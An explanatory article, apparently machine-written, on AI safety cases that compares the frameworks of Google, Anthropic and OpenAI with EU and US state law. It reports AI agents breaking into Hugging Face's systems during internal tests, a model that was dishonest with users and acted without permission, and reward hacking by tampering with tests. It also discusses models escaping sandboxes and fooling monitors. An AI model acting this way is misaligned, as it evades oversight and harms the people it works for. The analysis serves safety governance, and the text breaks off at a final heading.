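# Do safety case requirements keep frontier AI safety frameworks focused on substance?

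## How a safety case differs from a list of completed steps

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a handful of companies can afford to build them. Since September 2023, most of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and how it will act on the results. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades. In recent years, researchers, governments and some developers have proposed that AI companies write them too, before a large training run or a release.

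Supporters of a safety case requirement expect it to keep a company's attention on whether the model is safe. Opponents expect it to produce "paper safety", safety engineers' term for documentation that confirms a decision already made instead of testing it. Others would rather have developers publish risk reports, which set out a model's risks and the evidence for and against them, and whose writers need not conclude that the model is safe. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a safety case contains that a record of completed work lacks.

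### How a company can keep every promise and learn little

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under most of these frameworks, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and runs evaluations to test whether a model is near one. If it is, the company must add safeguards against misuse and protect the model from theft. Most frameworks also require the company to hold back the release if the safeguards are not ready.

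Checkbox compliance means completing the required steps or documents without finding out whether the system is safe. Suppose a framework requires a company to do three things before a release: run a set of biology and cyber tests, have a red team (people who attack the system as an adversary would) try to get past the safeguards, and publish a report. The company could complete all three even if the tests were too easy to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, the red team had only two days, and nobody with power over the release read the report before publication.

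An organisation can focus on completing steps rather than on safety without acting in bad faith. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied the safety work that preceded four accidents and government failures, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the Deepwater Horizon blowout. They point out that an organisation can show that it carried out a safety activity far more easily than it can show that the activity improved safety, and that its concern tends to drift towards what it can show. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby made the same complaint about standards for critical software, paraphrasing the attitude behind them as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

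The frameworks leave room for this drift. All twelve in the survey include safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, making this the least common of the nine elements the survey tracks. Yet a low score is very weak evidence of a model's limits if testers made little effort to draw out its capabilities.

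### Claim, argument and evidence

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks a safety case into three parts. The claim is what the writer asserts, and it must say precisely what "safe" means. The evidence is the facts the reasoning relies on, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the model was built. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim under investigation.

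A checklist has plenty of evidence and implies a claim, but it has no argument connecting the two. Published work on AI safety cases sometimes has the same gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies a diagram that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, leaving reviewers to guess why the evidence was enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account, adding the scope within which the argument holds and the objectives that the system must meet. In its illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch then uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues do not claim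 that the sketch would be good enough for a real model, but it shows how much more a safety case requires of its writer. Under a framework, reporting that the model scored below the threshold completes a step. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so the writer must also explain why a model below the threshold could not contribute to a disaster of that size, and why the test would have found the ability if the model had it.

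Process-based evidence shows that prescribed work was done, such as a review held or a test run. Product-based evidence shows how the system itself behaves, such as what the model produced when a skilled chemist pressed it for a synthesis route. A list of completed steps consists mostly of process-based evidence. That evidence is still needed to support test results. A result loses its value if the engineers tested an earlier version of the model, or if the people scoring the answers could not tell a working protocol from a broken one, and only records of the process can settle such doubts.

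Feakins and her or his co-authors go further.

Feakins and colleagues think it is not enough for a developer to test a finished model, find nothing wrong and call it safe. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and the tests before release are one step among many. They therefore want the argument for a model's safety to rest partly on decisions about training and design. This can fit with Buhl and colleagues' insistence on outcomes, because the evidence for a claim about an outcome can include how the developer built the system.

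### What a thousand failed attacks show

A checklist might record that the red team made 1,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards and none succeeded. If the attempts are independent and each has the same unknown chance *p* of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is close to zero if *p* is 1 in 100 and about 90% if *p* is 1 in 10,000. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.003, so the result supports a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the success rate. In general, when every attempt fails, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

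Now suppose the company releases the model and people make a million such attempts a day. At the bound, about 3,000 of them would succeed daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the evidence does not rule out 3,000. A red team of this size would usually miss a success rate of 1 in 10,000, which would still mean 100 successes a day. To bring the bound down to ten a day, the team would need 300,000 attempts without a success.

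| Claim | What the 1,000 clean attempts contribute | What the writer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The company did the red-teaming it promised | Full support | Nothing |
| Attacks like these succeed less than about 3 times in 1,000 | Support at 95% confidence | Reasons to treat the attempts as independent |
| Fewer than ten attacks a day will succeed after release | Very little: the bound allows 3,000 | Far more attempts or a defensible forecast, and reasons to think real attacks resemble the tested ones |
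| The model is safe enough to release | Very little | All of the above, plus what a success lets an attacker do, how fast the company would notice, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |

Most of the argument has to show that the test resembles real use. AISI says that, in general, a failed search for problems counts only alongside positive arguments that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team was capable and had good reason to succeed. So the writer has to state who the attackers were, how long they had, whether they could learn from each failure, and whether they faced the same model and safeguards that the public will get. A thousand attempts made by rewording twenty prompts fifty times each give much less information than a thousand distinct attempts would.

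Evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that helps somewhat with this difference in scale. Instead of recording only whether an attack worked, the researchers measure the probability that a given query draws out the harmful output, which is often small but above zero even for queries the model nearly always refuses. They take the ten test queries with the highest probabilities, transform the probabilities so that the extreme values fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. In tests on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

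This method improves on a bare count of failures, and a safety case could use it. It addresses the difference in scale between testing and deployment, but it assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who do not adapt.

A challenger would question that point. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them, such as "the red team attacked only in English." A counter-case is a challenger's structured argument that the safety case fails. Here, the challenger might argue that one attacker in a million could find a prompt that works and post it publicly, and that thousands of people would then copy it, raising the success rate within hours from nearly zero to nearly one. Counting independent attempts doesn't measure this risk, so the developer would have to answer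 with evidence about how quickly it detects and blocks a published attack. Someone must then accept or refuse the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and a checklist has no natural place for that decision.

### Four tests of substance

An argument can be as empty as a checklist, so the format alone doesn't show whether anyone learned anything. Rae and Alexander call a safety activity probatively blind when it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They chose their four cases because beliefs about safety had mattered in the run-up to each, so the cases show how false assurance arises but not how common it is. The cases still suggest what to look for. The four tests below are provisional and don't come from any standard or regulator. They apply equally to a framework, a safety case and a risk report.

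1. The claim could turn out false. "We carried out appropriate testing" can hardly fail once any testing has taken place, whereas "fewer than ten attacks a day will succeed" can. The writer should be able to name, before the results come in, a result that would count against the claim. On Deepwater Horizon the crew ran a pressure test on the well, got anomalous readings, and explained them with a previously unknown "bladder effect". Under that reading of the results, hardly any outcome could have shown that the well was unsafe.

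2. The evidence bears on the claim. Before Columbia broke up on re-entry, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle, using a software tool well outside the range of impacts for which anyone had validated it. The analysis was real work, and it told them little about that piece of foam. The thousand failed attacks have the same weakness if real attackers behave differently from the red team.

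3. Someone able to refute the claim has tried. Ability includes skill, time, access to the system and a reason to want to find the flaw. Reviews by the manufacturer's representatives and by the US aviation regulator all missed unjustified assumptions in the safety assessment of the Boeing 787's batteries, which later caught fire. External review, meaning examination of a safety case or risk report by people outside the developer, makes an honest attempt more likely. It does not guarantee one.

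4. The decision changes if the claim fails. Columbia's managers had officially shared their belief that the foam strike posed no safety issue before any analysis began, which left the analysis little to decide. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. A hold of that kind is visible from outside, which makes this test easier to apply than the others.

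Rae and Alexander count an activity as blind when it leaves the organisation's beliefs unchanged. Taken literally, that would make every sound test of a safe system blind, because such a test confirms what people already thought. The yardstick should be whether a bad result would have changed anything, and outsiders can often judge that only from what the company did when results were bad.

A plain framework can do well by these tests. If a company fixes a score in advance, tests hard against it and holds back any model that exceeds it, the company is making a claim that can fail and basing its decision on that claim. A long safety case that nobody tried to refute does worse. Safety cases have a narrower advantage, which is that the writer must write down the connecting steps so that critics can challenge them. Even advocates of safety cases at AISI accept that nobody yet knows how to write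 a full and correct one for a frontier model, so for now any requirement would produce partial ones.

### Who sets the requirement

A safety case requirement can come from the developer itself or from a legislature. A developer that sets its own requirement decides what counts as meeting it and can rewrite it. If the requirement is law, regulators and courts share in interpreting it, and the company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI now covers its legal duties and its voluntary practices in separate documents. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework aimed at specific regulatory obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework still holds the internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, according to OpenAI (2026).

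Who sets a requirement does not determine what it demands, since a law can require only completed steps and a company can require a full argument of itself. Buhl and colleagues compare regulation by specific rules with regulation by safety case and find that neither is better in general. Rules are public and easy to check, but they go out of date and can leave loopholes. Safety cases adapt to new systems and put the burden of proof on the developer, who usually knows more than the regulator. However, a weak case may pass because approval depends on a reviewer's judgement.

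California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing their approach to matters such as capability thresholds. Each developer writes much of its framework's content, so if it writes a list of steps, the law requires it to follow those steps.

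## What developers and laws now ask for

Company policies and laws use much the same terms for two different duties. One is to assess a model's risks and publish the results, which a company can do whatever the results are. The other is to show that the risks are acceptable, which requires an argument and may not be possible. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised such an argument at some point, but for different stages of a model's life, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise.

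### Google: a safety case once a model crosses a threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026, according to the version list on its *Frontier safety* page. The framework defines capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for AI research.

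The second version, from February 2025, made a safety case part of the response when a model reaches one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as "an assessable argument" that severe risks had been "minimised to an acceptable level". The company would have to submit this argument to an internal governance body, and the model would go on general release only if that body approved.

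Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still requires a safety case but loosens the standard. The argument has to show that risks have been "reduced to an appropriate level". Neither "acceptable" nor "appropriate" is defined by a number, so a reviewer must decide how much risk is too much before rejecting a safety case. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a ceiling of one in ten million per year, which gives a reviewer something definite to check.

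Version 3.0 also lists factors the argument may rely on. Some concern the model and its safeguards, such as whether tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past the safeguards) imply substantially less risk than an unprotected model would pose. Others are how widely Google will deploy the model, how often people have tried this sort of misuse before, and what rival models can already do. If a competitor's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk.

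A safety case arguing that a model adds little risk can be honest and well supported without showing that the model is safe. Suppose two companies each have a public model that gives an attacker the same help. Each can correctly argue that its model adds little risk because the other's is already available, even though withdrawing both models would remove the danger.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current text, gives the safety case a slightly less direct role in the decision to accept risk. Under version 3.0, the assessment of safeguards "takes the form of a safety case". The new version commits Google to an assessment of the remaining risk that is "informed by a supplemental safety case", so the safety case is now one input to the assessment. Google's reviewers may treat it exactly as they did before, but the new wording lets them accept the risk on other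 grounds.

Google does not require a safety case for a model that reaches no critical level. It deems such a model's risk acceptable on the ground that "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. To support this inability argument, Google runs "early warning evaluations", gives the model tools and extra computing power to bring out its abilities, and sets alert thresholds meant to go off before a critical level is reached. But if those tests miss an ability, Google never writes the safety case that might have exposed the mistake.

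There are other gaps in coverage:

- Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones. A model that reaches only a tracked level gets an assessment of its remaining risk and no safety case. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances.
- Under version 3.0, a later release of the same model needed a new risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1 Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its earlier justification for accepting the risk.
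- Training is outside the scope. For misuse, Google has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level only for deployment outside the company. For models that could speed up AI research, the duty extends to high-risk internal use, but not to further development.

Google's rules for protecting a model against theft do not call for a safety case in the way its deployment rules do. Google can meet a recommended security level, or judge its security adequate on grounds such as matching what other companies do for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) outweigh the risks.

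In version 3.1, Google calls the approver "the appropriate governance function". The bodies it has named elsewhere are all internal. Google draws up response plans when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, quotes Google as assigning those plans to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, and Trust & Compliance Council.

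### Anthropic: from an affirmative case to a risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once made the most explicit promise to make a safety argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised to "develop an affirmative case". This case would identify the most pressing risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that the developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced these risks "to acceptable levels".

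To meet that duty, Anthropic had to name the dangers, explain why its measures dealt with them, and reach a conclusion about any danger that remained. Running a set of tests would not have been enough. But the duty applied only once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it covered misaligned goals, while other parts of the policy covered misuse by people.

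Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, replaces the affirmative case with risk reports and adds a published roadmap of planned safety work. The change matters most when the evidence for safety is poor. Anthropic previously fell short of its commitment if the writer could not honestly conclude that the risk was acceptable, but it can now meet its commitment with a report that the risk is high. Anthropic also withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An unfavourable report therefore has less effect on what the company must do next, whether or not the change makes reports more candid.

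### OpenAI: guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's older commitments concern results. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, 2025). A model at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI records its findings in Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group uses these to make a recommendation, and management decides (*OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, The Decoder). OpenAI also kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk did not rise.

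The framework is more than a list of steps, because "sufficiently minimize" is a standard that a company can fail to meet. But at least in these summaries, it doesn't explicitly require the company to write out why its safeguards meet that standard. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

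The idea of a safety case for training came after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were undergoing internal tests, so safeguards that apply only at release would have come too late. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

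OpenAI believes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It said the documentation would "ideally" rise to the level of a safety case, but called safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

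Press accounts differed on how firm OpenAI's guidelines were. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in a Chinese financial outlet, described them as requiring a completed safety argument before a training run starts or continues, and reported that OpenAI was already putting them into practice internally. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* treated them as proposals and noted that they leave out both internal and external deployment. OpenAI's own wording is closer to the Indian Express account. In September, the company thought a run should need documentation, which it hoped would become a real safety case.

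OpenAI's definition is also looser than Google's. It describes safety cases as evidence-based "arguments about risk", so an argument that the risk is too high could qualify. Google's definition requires a safety case to show that the risk has fallen to an appropriate level.

### What OpenAI would put in the safety case

OpenAI's technical guidelines cover three layers of protection, and most of them are concrete enough for an auditor to check.

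Alignment training is meant to stop bad behaviour from forming. The main worry is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its work. If the grader rewards this, training makes it more common. OpenAI would therefore have AI agents search for and repair flawed training tasks, have people review the data as well, and adjust graders to penalise exploits. It would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it for the score, and monitors could then no longer rely on the chain of thought.

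Containment starts from the assumption that some bad behaviour will form anyway. Models train in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the outside world. OpenAI would have versions of the model saved during training attack the sandbox to find its weaknesses. It would test any service the model could reach in the same way, such as a stored copy of web pages. It would keep the agents' transcripts on write-once storage, so that neither a model nor a careless engineer could change them before an investigation.

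The third layer is live monitoring. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, which catch nearly all misbehaviour of the known types, even if they also raise false alarms. A high-priority alert goes to someone on call. According to 卜, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time. This protects against an alert that everyone ignores, but not against an engineer who acknowledges the alert, misreads it and lets the run go on.

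The operational rules come closer to an argument. A senior leader is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would count this in performance reviews. A colleague from another team writes a dissent, and senior leaders have veto power. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run. That last rule is valuable because a safety case can stop being true during a run.

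After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by experiment. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model many times to measure how often the behaviour recurs. OpenAI would publish the findings afterwards and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible.

### Why the list might not add up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, welcomed the guidelines. He thought a full and sincere implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that "doing all of it would add up" to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about the habit of listing risks. OpenAI would have the writer address whether the list of remaining risks is complete, but a list can only include risks that somebody thought of.

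His doubt is about systems more capable than today's, and he gives little argument for it in the post. A more general reason to share it is that controls may not fail independently. Each control on OpenAI's list produces evidence, and the developer has to explain in the safety case how that evidence combines. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox during a run, and the monitors miss 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 2,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at fooling monitors. If they miss half of its escapes, the chance becomes 1 in 200, even though the controls are the same and every item on the list is complete.

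The containment tests raise a similar question, because the saved version of the model that attacks the sandbox on Monday may be weaker than the version that training produces on Friday. A developer can mark the sandbox as red-teamed on a checklist after Monday's test, but in a safety case for the whole run it has to explain why the result still holds on Friday, or state how often it will repeat the test.

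OpenAI presented the controls as initial guidelines for what should be part of a safety case, and an argument about containment would be worthless without them. The problem would be treating a completed list of controls as the argument itself. As a practical addition, Mowshowitz proposes counting misbehaviour as an incident as soon as the model intends or attempts it, even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons the plan for strategic reasons. Otherwise a company could take a series of blocked attempts as proof that its safeguards work and overlook the evidence that training produced a model that keeps trying to misbehave.

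### What OpenAI now has in force

The language had changed by November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company reported that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". At OpenAI, a model needs a "safety review" before it moves from research to internal use by employees, and again before external release.

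The firm requirement is therefore the review, which can consist of procedural steps. OpenAI has introduced safety cases but does not say in that post that a model needs one to advance. Its wording on oversight is also loose, since decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The technical commitments are firmer. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, using sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter that isolates the whole cluster. It continually has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. It monitors most internal and external deployment, including all internal use of models with tools.

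OpenAI also pointed to two decisions that set back its own work: pausing internal training and withholding a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding the model is good evidence that a bad result can change a decision. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the decision became public on the same day as the guidelines, when safety cases were still an aspiration, so ordinary release testing seems to have been enough to stop this model.

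On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study AI systems. OpenAI described their assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo is to examine four claims, each of which could turn out false: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

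Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Their plan would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

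The proposed plan leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. The choice of measure is also unsettled. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If perplexity determined when a company had to make a safety argument, the company could delay by disputing the measurement.

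### The European Union: a justification that names its own limits

The closest thing to a safety case in law comes from the European Union. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each such model, justifying why the risks are acceptable.

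OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet this duty, commits the company to explaining in writing why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, and to naming the circumstances it can foresee in which that explanation "may no longer hold". OpenAI therefore has to defend a conclusion and, before anyone challenges it, write down what would defeat it, which a list of steps would not require.

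The strictness of the duty depends on what "acceptable" means, and the company has a large say in that. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This sets a threshold for the size of the harm, but the passage on accepting risk sets no maximum probability, although OpenAI does consider probability there and adds safety margins. It judges models against capability tiers that it wrote itself. For cyberattacks, the top tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

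Some of OpenAI's rules make the justification harder to write carelessly. The company treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk.

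The evidence is much thinner for some risks than for others. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its work on harmful manipulation is still at an early stage, and it thinks monitoring after release handles that risk better than testing before it. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI improving itself. The code calls for a justification in each of these areas, so readers of a Model Report would need to notice that the paragraph on manipulation rests on much less evidence than the one on cyberattacks.

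Developers send the justification to a regulator, the AI Office, so someone outside the company sees it. But they don't need the office's approval before release, and the public sees at most a summary.

### The American states: describe the approach and follow it

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, instead mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claims its model is safe takes on some legal exposure. But the act does not require companies to make or defend that claim.

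A stronger duty can still arise indirectly. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its California framework and as the public summary of its European one. California law obliges OpenAI to follow that framework, which includes a promise to document why the risks are acceptable. If that reading is right, California law now binds OpenAI to provide a justification that Europe asked for, because OpenAI covered both regimes with one document. A company that kept its European promises in a separate document would avoid this.

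New York at first came closer to regulating outcomes. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would not have required a written safety case, but a developer facing a lawsuit would have needed something like one to defend its release. Amendments made after the governor signed it removed the ban and brought the act close to California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. The act takes effect in January 2027.

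Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Shared standards may therefore come from the industry itself.

| Who | Trigger | Argument or steps | Public or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | A model reaches a critical capability level and Google plans to deploy it | Argument, as one input to a risk assessment | Framework public; safety case goes to an internal body |
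| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 | Regular risk reports | An account of the risks, with no duty to conclude that they are acceptable | Reports public |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | High capability before release; Critical capability during development too | A standard for results, with reports on capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI planned to publish the reports with each new model |
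| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | A frontier reinforcement learning run | Steps, with an argument as the aim | Incident findings public; safety case open to internal overseers and auditors |
| OpenAI, practice described in November 2026 | A move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release | A safety review; safety cases in use, but their role at each stage is unclear | Apollo to publish two reports on its assessment |
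| EU code of practice | Release of a model with systemic risk by a company that signed the code | Argument, including the conditions that would defeat it | Goes to the AI Office; at most a summary for the public |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Being a large frontier developer; release of a new model | Steps, plus whatever the developer's own framework promises | Framework and summaries of assessments public |
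| New York, RAISE Act | Being a large frontier developer, from January 2027 | Steps | Framework public |

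## The view that a required argument keeps attention on safety

Most of the duties now in force let a company stop once it has run its tests and published the results. Supporters of a safety case requirement want the company to also argue, from those results, that the model is safe enough. They expect this to improve the tests, because staff who know they will have to defend a conclusion have a reason to design tests that could support it.

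Buhl and colleagues gave a full version of this view in 2024. They would keep frameworks, and a developer could base its safety case on its own framework, for instance by arguing that a model crosses none of the capability thresholds. But the developer would also have to explain why a company that follows the framework avoids unacceptable risk. Suppose a framework puts a threshold at 60% on a biology test. Staff can check compliance by looking at the model's score, but the writer of a safety case has to explain why a model that scores 59% can't help anyone build a weapon, which would expose a threshold that was only a guess.

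On this view, a model needs a safety case even if it crosses no threshold. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example about such a model. Google, by contrast, writes a safety case only after a model reaches a critical capability level.

### The burden of proof

Starting by assuming a system is unsafe matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose graders disagree about a third of the answers in a biology evaluation, and the company wants to release the model on Friday. If its framework requires safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold, the release can go ahead without a finding that the model crossed one, unless managers choose to treat doubt as a crossing. If the framework requires a safety case, the release has to wait because the evidence doesn't support the claim that the model is safe.

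Buhl and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer a common objection, that nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe. They agree that nobody does, but they think a developer that can't make an adequate argument shouldn't deploy the model, so the difficulty is no reason to postpone the requirement. They also consider whether a developer might have good reasons to be confident a model is safe but be unable to write them down easily, and they find it hard to imagine such a case in practice.

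Their near-term advice is milder. They want developers to start writing safety cases now, partly because practice is the best way to improve the method, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on the early ones. They also accept that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers what a good safety case looks like.

### Making the hidden steps visible

A company that releases a model after good test results has already reasoned from the results to the release, even if nobody wrote the reasoning down. Buhl and colleagues see several benefits in writing it down. Reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, and people who disagree can work out whether they disagree about a test result or about what the result implies. A senior manager who doesn't know the system well can learn whether it is safe and under what conditions.

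Staff can also use a safety case to trace the effects of bad news. Buhl and colleagues at AISI give the example of an incident response team that finds a new jailbreak on social media. If the developer wrote a safety case before release, the team can check whether the argument allowed for such a jailbreak and which safeguards it relied on, then decide whether those safeguards are still good enough. With only a list of completed tests, the team would have to reconstruct the reasoning during the incident.

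The gain is easiest to see in the confidence that a developer places in each claim, which Buhl and colleagues would have the writer state. Take a safety case that rests on four claims:

1. The company's list of dangerous abilities leaves out nothing important.
2. A model below every threshold can't contribute to a disaster.
3. The tests would have found any ability above a threshold.
4. Users won't push the model past a threshold after release.

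Suppose the argument works only if four claims are all true, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Dependence between the claims can't lower this below 80%, because the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. If a single mistake would make all four false together, the figure could be as high as 95%.

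A company's argument that depends on four nearly certain claims can thus have an almost one-in-five chance of failing. On a checklist, the same four items would all be ticked, and readers would not see that risk.

The 81% is confidence in the argument. The model may be harmless even if one of the claims is false, but the company would no longer have shown that it is. Doubt about the argument matters a great deal when the target is strict. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a one in ten million chance of disaster per year. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 whenever the argument fails, the 19% doubt about the argument contributes a risk of about 1 in 54,000 per year. That is more than 180 times the ceiling, however low the risk is when the argument holds.

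The same arithmetic helps a company decide where to work next:

| Confidence in the four claims | All four true, if independent | All four true, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 70% | 68% | 67% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 90% | 87% | 87% |

In the second row, the company would gain only two points by making its three strong claims certain, but 19 by raising the weak one to 90%. The strong claims are often easier to work on, since a company can always run more of the tests it already knows how to run. The weak claim is likely to be something like the claim that the list of dangers is complete, for which no standard test exists.

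The percentages are judgements, and AISI lists how to quantify confidence among its open problems. A writer who wants the release to go ahead can claim 99% confidence when only 90% is justified, but a reviewer can then ask where the 99% came from.

### Combining evidence, and letting the argument expire

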